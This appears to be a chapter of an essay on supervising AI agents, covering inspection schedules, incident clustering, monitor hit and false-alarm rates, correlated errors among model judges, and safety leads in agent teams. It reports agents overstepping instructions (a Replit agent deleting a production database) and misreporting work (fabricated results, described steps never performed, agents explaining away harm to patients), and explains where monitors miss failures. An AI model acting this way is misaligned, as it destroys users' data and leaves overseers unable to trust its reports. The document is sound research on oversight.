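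Some of those developers said careful planning allowed them to look away. One reported leaving agents to run "for days without interruption" and coming back to clean code. Another had set up automatic monitors for agents that got stuck, so a program checked frequently and the developer stepped in only when alerted.

Microsoft researchers had found even less monitoring a year earlier. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, they interviewed 17 developers, twelve of them from Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers said they rarely monitored their agents in real time, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. Those who did mostly skimmed it. The developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards.

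The researchers sensibly suggest that this was because these developers divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so they could check the result instead of the process. In terms of the inspection model, they looked at short intervals, but at moments when the work was complete and they could test it. This explanation applies less well to agents that run for hours or days.

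Watching also gave developers little to act on. Agents sometimes gave confident but wrong accounts of their own reasoning. Developers instead noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. When they did spot a mistake, correcting the agent mid-run often failed. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. If intervening during a run mostly means starting over, spotting a fault early shortens the failed run but saves the developer little time.

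The developers checked more closely when a mistake would do more harm. One whose code was part of a larger system read and approved every line. Another, who was building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". This matches the square-root formula, since *L* is large in the first case and small in the second.

The weak point is the review. Developers understood code they hadn't written only superficially, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each correction they felt they had to reread everything, because the agent might have changed other parts. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Developers on Reddit described the same difficulty, and several kept reading the code or wrote the hardest parts themselves so that they would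 still understand the system.

This is the out-of-the-loop problem in a new setting, and it means that the cost of a look isn't fixed. Suppose a look costs *a* + *bT*, because twice as long an interval leaves twice as much code to read. The best interval then stays the same, since the developer has to read that code sooner or later anyway. But if developers also lose track of the system while they are away, the cost will rise faster than the amount of code. With a cost of *a* + *cT*², the best interval becomes

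*T* = √(2*a*/(2*c* + *rL*)).

For *a* = 5, *r* = 0.1 and *L* = 100, the interval is one hour without the extra term and half an hour with *c* = 15. Losing track of the agent's work is therefore a reason to look more often, even if the agent fails no more often than before.

Reviewing an agent's work also lowers the fan-out. If an agent needs five minutes of instructions and then works alone for 55, one person could run twelve without review. If reviewing that work takes 25 minutes, the person is busy for 30 minutes of each 85-minute cycle, and the fan-out is below three.

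### Taking back control

Checking on a fixed schedule suits a machine that fails at a constant rate. An agent's failure rate may not be constant, because the agent reads its own earlier output and can build on its mistakes. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. It had fabricated data and test results before the deletion, so a supervisor who noticed would have had a reason to take over in time.

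Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, base their model of supervision on such warning signs. They distinguish state incidents, in which an agent has or reports a false idea of its surroundings, from action incidents, in which it attempts something impossible or not allowed. In one recorded session, an action incident occurred when an agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. A state incident followed when the agent reported that a login step was missing from a file, although it had looked at source code containing that step.

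To describe how one incident raises the risk of others, they use a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. In its simplest form, with a single type of incident, the rate at time *t* is

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *α* exp(−*β*(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where *μ* is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier incidents, at times *tᵢ*. Each incident raises the rate by *α*, and the increase fades at a speed set by *β*. Yan and colleagues use a version in which either type of incident can raise the rate of both.

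Combined with the inspection model, this gives a rough idea of how a supervisor should respond. Take a background rate of 0.1 per hour, an *α* of 0.3 and a *β* of 1, with a look costing 5 and an undetected hour costing 100 as before:

| Moment | Failures per hour | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| No recent incident | 0.100 | 60 minutes |
| Just after an incident | 0.400 | 30 minutes |
| One hour later | 0.210 | 41 minutes |
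| Three hours later | 0.115 | 56 minutes |

After a failure, the supervisor looks twice as often, then gradually looks less often.

Yan and colleagues tested whether agents' incidents cluster by comparing predictions that used the history of incidents with predictions that didn't. They used two sets of records. The first contained 163 sessions of coding agents from five software projects. On the 78 sessions held out for testing, which had 52 incidents in all, using the history improved the prediction of when incidents would happen by 10 nats, a unit of logarithmic likelihood. This means each incident was, on average, about a fifth more likely under the model that used the history. The second set contained 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals and constraints, with 270 failures in about 9,000 decisions. Using the history improved predictions on this set by 4.2 nats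 per thousand decisions.

These are modest improvements, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The labels are provisional, and the team tried other versions of the model before settling on the final test. Incidents may cluster because an early mistake causes later ones or because the task is hard, and the comparison could only partly account for task difficulty. A recent incident is a warning in either case, so a supervisor can still use it to decide when to look. But whether a correction will prevent further trouble depends heavily on which explanation is right.

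Their model of supervision assumes the causal explanation, that one incident tends to lead to the next. At any time, either the agent works alone or a person directs the work with the agent's help. The person chooses what to do, how much effort to put into checking, and how readily to switch from one arrangement to the other. Checking weakens the link between incidents. Human work has a higher cost than the agent's, and each handover adds a further cost. The handover cost discourages the person from taking over at each small alarm and giving control back a minute later.

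The equations are too complicated to solve directly, so a reinforcement learning program finds a good policy by trial and error in simulation. The program tracks past incidents only through running totals that fade at different speeds. In the simulations, leaving a person in charge throughout produced the best and steadiest work at the highest operating cost, while leaving the agent alone produced the worst and least steady work at the lowest cost. The learned policy switched between the two and scored better overall than either. It also outperformed a policy trained without the running totals and came close to an approximate benchmark with full information.

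That is evidence that the history of incidents is useful if the world resembles the model. Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for a supervisor who has been away. The first is that the person is reliable, though expensive, as soon as they take over. The cost of a handover could represent some of the time they need to catch up, but not the mistakes they might make before they know what the agent has done.

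The other assumption is that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that with delays, incidents could accumulate before anyone takes over, and that sustained supervision might then be worth more. The problem is worst for state incidents, because an agent that is wrong about its surroundings will report that nothing is wrong. A developer who accepts that report will assume the failure rate is low and wait longer before checking again, when the model implies a shorter wait.

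## How well artificial supervisors detect failures

A program can check an agent's work every few minutes at little cost, and some developers already use other agents for this. Frequent checks reduce losses only if the program detects failures. An automaton supervisor comes with a proof that covers everything in its model. Nobody can offer such a proof for a language model that checks another model's work, so one has to measure how often it is wrong.

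### Hits, misses and false alarms

A supervisor errs when it lets a harmful action pass (a miss) or flags a harmless one (a false alarm). Flagging a harmful action is a hit. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, describes how these outcomes depend on each other.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its supervisor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones:

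| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Harmless** | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

The supervisor is right about 99 percent of the actions, but a supervisor that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9 percent. Only one alarm in twelve is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, the 109 alarms take nine hours, and after eleven false alarms in a row, that person may not check the twelfth carefully.

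The share of alarms that are real is

*ph*/(*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When failures are common, the same supervisor does much better. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept an agent's freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's model Fable 5, so about 84 of every 100 projects fail. A supervisor with the error rates above would flag 76 of those 84 and raise a false alarm about once in 600 projects. A trial on mostly faulty work therefore gives a poor idea of how useful a supervisor will be when nearly everything is fine.

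The two error rates also depend on a threshold. Suppose the supervisor gives each action a suspicion score and flags it if the score is high enough. Let the scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let those of harmful actions follow the same curve shifted up by *d*. Rates of 90 and 1 percent correspond to a *d* of about 3.6 and a threshold of 2.33. If *d* stays the same and only the threshold moves, the results are:

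| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 2.33 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 1.28 | 9.9 | 999 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about 45 false alarms for each additional hit, and moving from the second to the third adds about 1,000. A rate of 1,000 may be acceptable for an agent that could delete a customer database, but even 45 is probably too many for one that tidies a calendar.

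Only a larger *d* can improve both columns at once. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since any supervisor can reach a hit rate of 100 percent by flagging everything.

### Shared blind spots

One way to catch more failures is to add a second supervisor and act if either one raises an alarm. The benefit depends on how often the second supervisor misses harmful actions that the first has also missed. If each misses 10 percent of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they miss 1 percent. If the second misses half of the actions the first missed, together they miss 5 percent, and if both miss exactly the same actions, they still miss 10 percent.

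A second supervisor also adds false alarms. If two supervisors each flag 1 percent of the harmless actions and their errors are independent, they raise about 200 false alarms in the example above instead of 100. The worst pair would miss the same failures but raise different false alarms, because the second supervisor would then double the work of checking false alarms without catching any new failures.

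Language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

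Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and architectures differed. On these figures, using two strong models from different developers provides a less independent second opinion than it appears to.

Shared errors matter whenever a supervisor checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. Suppose a worker answers 100 four-option questions wrongly, and the supervisor also gets 50 of them wrong. If the supervisor's errors were spread randomly over the wrong options, it would approve about 17 of the worker's answers. If it picks the same wrong option as the worker in 60 percent of those 50 cases, it approves 30.

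Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement by using the most accurate model from each company to judge all the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted answers that repeated its own mistakes. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers when its own were wrong. In signal detection terms, misses outnumber false alarms when a strong model supervises a weak one, and the reverse is true when a weak model supervises a strong one.

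*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them answered incorrectly. If each model had independently missed half the questions, the chance of all 37 missing any particular one would be less than one in a hundred billion. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. A few of these questions may have a faulty answer key, and others are presumably just hard. But a hard case that every supervisor on a panel gets wrong is still a blind spot for the panel.

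Newer evidence also suggests that models make correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. Correlated errors must explain much of the vote's result, because 15 independent models that were each only 80 percent accurate would produce a correct majority more than 99 percent of the time.

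A panel could still be useful if it sent every disagreement to a person instead of voting. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a unanimous answer can have been wrong on at most 1.6 percent, and the panel would miss very few errors. How practical this would be depends on how often the models disagree, since many disagreements would concern answers that the best model had got right.

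### Preference for their own work

A supervisor may also be too lenient toward its own work, and more capable models don't seem to be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output and could increase it.

Such leniency would be harmful because even the best models produce work a supervisor ought to reject. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models, including the two that led its capability index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

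An earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), contains a good example of the kind of error a supervisor would have to catch. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then prominently reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when the low limit had caused them.

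A model that approves its own wrong answer may prefer its own output, or it may have a blind spot that makes it repeat its mistake when judging, in which case it would approve the same answer from anyone else. To tell the two apart, researchers need to show a judge its own faulty work and somebody else's work with the same fault. A preference acts like a higher threshold for flagging faults in the model's own work, so a designer who knows its size can compensate by lowering the threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't help with a blind spot, because the faulty work looks no more suspicious to the model than sound work. Having a different model do the judging helps with both, though less with blind spots if the second model shares them.

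A test at Carnegie Mellon University shows how hard it is to interpret a model's verdicts when its own work is among the work it judges. Specialists from the US Department of Energy's national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Nine models each wrote a paper on every problem, and one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, judged all 135 papers, checking each four times. According to Inc. Russia, it found that 114 fell short of scientific integrity. Most often the models had described steps they never carried out, and some gave figures that contradicted their own logs.

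The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was hardly lenient overall. It rejected four of its own 15 papers but passed the other 11, compared with only six for the next best model, also from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra may have done the best work, but a second judge from another company would have made that easier to believe.

Human scientists also reviewed the verdicts. They agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case and about its scientific quality in roughly two thirds of cases. Two scientists might not agree with each other about quality much more often than that, so the two-thirds figure alone doesn't show that the judge was worse than a person.

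### Artificial and human reviewers

Human overseers are an imperfect standard of comparison for artificial ones. Gaube and colleagues note that people can miss inaccurate output and introduce errors and biases of their own. They argue that how well anyone detects errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work.

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared human and AI reviewers directly. They run a service that pays academics to review draft papers before journal submission. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a review to match each one. GPT-5.5, a different company's model, then judged which review in each pair was better, and three former journal editors judged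 ten of the pairs.

GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time, and the editors preferred it 87 percent of the time. If each editor judged all ten pairs, they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. King said he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing. The service paid its human reviewers well, and editors of major journals had called its reviews among the best they had seen, so the comparison group was not weak.

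The gap between 100 and 87 percent is a small reason for caution about AI judges. The editors, who saw only ten pairs, sometimes found the human review better, while the model never did. Using a different company's model should have limited self-preference, but models from different companies may still prefer the same style of review.

The comparison also measures the overall quality of a review, not how many errors it catches. "Weaknesses" was one of the seven areas in which the AI reviews scored higher, so the editors presumably thought the reviews identified real problems. But a review that lists ten weaknesses, three of them imaginary, can look more thorough than one that lists the five that matter. Counting hits and false alarms would require papers with known errors.

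The material a reviewer sees may matter more than the reviewer's identity. In an experiment by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions, 936 AI agents carried out and published 936 studies over 12 weeks and criticized each other's work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that agents overlooked errors in the experimental code when evaluation relied on the papers' text alone. In the last week, one group of agents founded a journal, where running the code and data caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

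This resembles the case of the stuck valve, where two machines both report completion but only one has checked. If a paper describes an analysis correctly but the program behind it contains a mistake, the mistake doesn't appear in the text, so neither a better model nor a lower threshold will find it there. Rerunning the program takes more work than reading the paper. Under the inspection model, that is a reason to check less often but to rerun the program each time.

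### Reviewers and safety leads in agent teams

Supervisors inside a team of agents face the same problem, because each member may see only part of the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine and compared what they built. One agent in the team was the project manager and divided the job among eight programmers. The manager could read the team's files but had no tools to change them. All nine ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five models from Anthropic's Claude family, usually about 30 times for each arrangement.

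One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 more, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

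Nobody can meet both. With *n* of the 100 patients treated, the average cost is

(4,000*n* + 500(100 − *n*))/100 = 500 + 35*n*,

so a limit of $1,000 allows 14 treatments, enough for half the sepsis cases at best. Catching 27 of the 28 costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose where between these goals to put the program's threshold.

Teams generally made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

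Srinivasan and colleagues then changed the team in various ways, several of which amount to adding a supervisor:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis gap |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | partial improvement with two models |
| Another agent must approve each piece of work | not effective |
| The same, with instructions to look for safety problems | not effective |
| Every programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole | not effective |
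| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager | not effective |
| One programmer is safety lead and may change any file | effective with three models, uneven with two |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | modest and inconsistent |
| Safety lead and specification together | effective with all five |

Surprisingly, review failed. The researchers tried three kinds of reviewer (one assigned to each programmer, the other programmers, or the manager). Reviewers given safety instructions were supposed to test how each piece affected the whole system, but they could only approve a piece or send it back. The safety lead had a narrower title but more power, because it could repair a fault wherever it came from.

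To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tested less and discovered harm less often. When they did discover it, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it in bystanders at emergencies since the 1960s.

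Testing, discovering and fixing accounted for most of the difference between single agents and teams. Averaged over the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's, but the advantage fell to four points among runs with the same record of these three behaviors. In the same comparison, the safety lead's advantage over an ordinary team fell from 26 points to six. The specification's advantage of 15 points hardly changed. It apparently made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program without making them check the whole.

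This explanation is tentative. The model that read the records belongs to the same family as the agents and had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. Runs in which agents test more may also differ in other ways.

The size of the gap varied from job to job. When the agents built a news recommender, with one goal of avoiding misinformation and another of attracting readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. Combining a lead with a specification was again the most reliable remedy, though it still left Opus 4.6 with a gap of eight points. Diffusion of responsibility also appeared here, but it explained the results less well, and did so consistently only for Opus 4.7.

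In a third experiment, agents wrote consulting proposals for requests that ranged from waste management at a car factory to getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams scored worse than a single agent on an ethics scale, but adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised their score above the single agent's. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Any bias toward Claude's style should have affected both sides of the comparison, so it matters less here than it would in a comparison of different companies' models.

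The sepsis and news experiments mostly measure where a team sets its threshold. A program that treated every patient would catch all the sepsis cases and get a perfect safety score. Safety and low cost conflict so strongly that a better safety score nearly always came with higher costs, and a team with a safety lead was not necessarily better at telling the sick from the healthy. The safety lead did improve supervision of the building process, because agents more often ran the whole program and responded to what they found.

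### Planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning

Nearly all of these experiments concern monitoring, and they leave Sheridan's other four tasks covered very unevenly:

| Task | Tests with an artificial supervisor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | leading a mixed team in a game | a human leader did better |
| Teaching | a manager's safety specification | modest, inconsistent help |
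| Monitoring | judging answers, papers and finished projects | useful, but with shared errors and some self-preference |
| Intervening | safety leads; prompts for revision | leads helped when they had the power to make repairs |
| Learning | almost none | unknown |

The evidence on planning is weak. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026), a press release from a company with its own platform for evaluating how AI works with people, describes more than 900 rounds of a computer game in which a virtual rope connected the players. Teams of two people and one AI agent did better when a person directed the strategy than when the agent did. Human teams won 84 percent of their 25 games, and teams made up only of AI agents won 14 percent of 800. Such a game also rewards timing and coordinated movement, so the results reveal little about whether a model could plan a week's work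 for other agents. The manager in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments did plan, but the researchers never compared its division of the work with a person's.

In an experiment on intervening, Toxtli and Li (2026, *Supervisory Control Theory for LLM Revision*) had a language model revise papers submitted to three machine learning conferences. Some prompts organized the revision according to supervisory control theory, which here means a framework for how people oversee automated systems and is unrelated to Ramadge and Wonham's automata. The comparison prompts either asked for a single revision or had the model improve its own draft in two passes, using the same information from the reviews.

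The structured prompts produced revisions significantly closer to those the papers' authors had made, with medium to large effects. The prompts ranked in the same order in a check with another company's model. But an AI judge rated all the revisions as practically equal in quality. The structure therefore made the model revise more like the authors without clearly improving the papers. Authors also make some changes only to satisfy a reviewer, so resemblance to their revisions is an indirect measure of whether the model corrected the right things. A more informative test would plant errors in the papers and count how many each kind of prompt removed and how many sound passages it spoiled.

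Monitoring has the most evidence, but few experiments report both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for a supervisor watching an agent at work. Most measure agreement, preference, or accuracy on questions with a known answer. Agents can also behave differently when something is watching them, so error rates measured in a test may not hold afterwards.

Teaching and learning have hardly been tested. A specification that the manager writes once, before the work starts, covers only the first part of teaching. In the sepsis experiment each run started afresh, so a safety lead could not use what went wrong in one run to improve another. The editor of the agents' journal did keep a public log of its mistakes. Testing whether such a supervisor learns from its log would require giving it a long series of similar jobs and checking whether its misses and false alarms became rarer.
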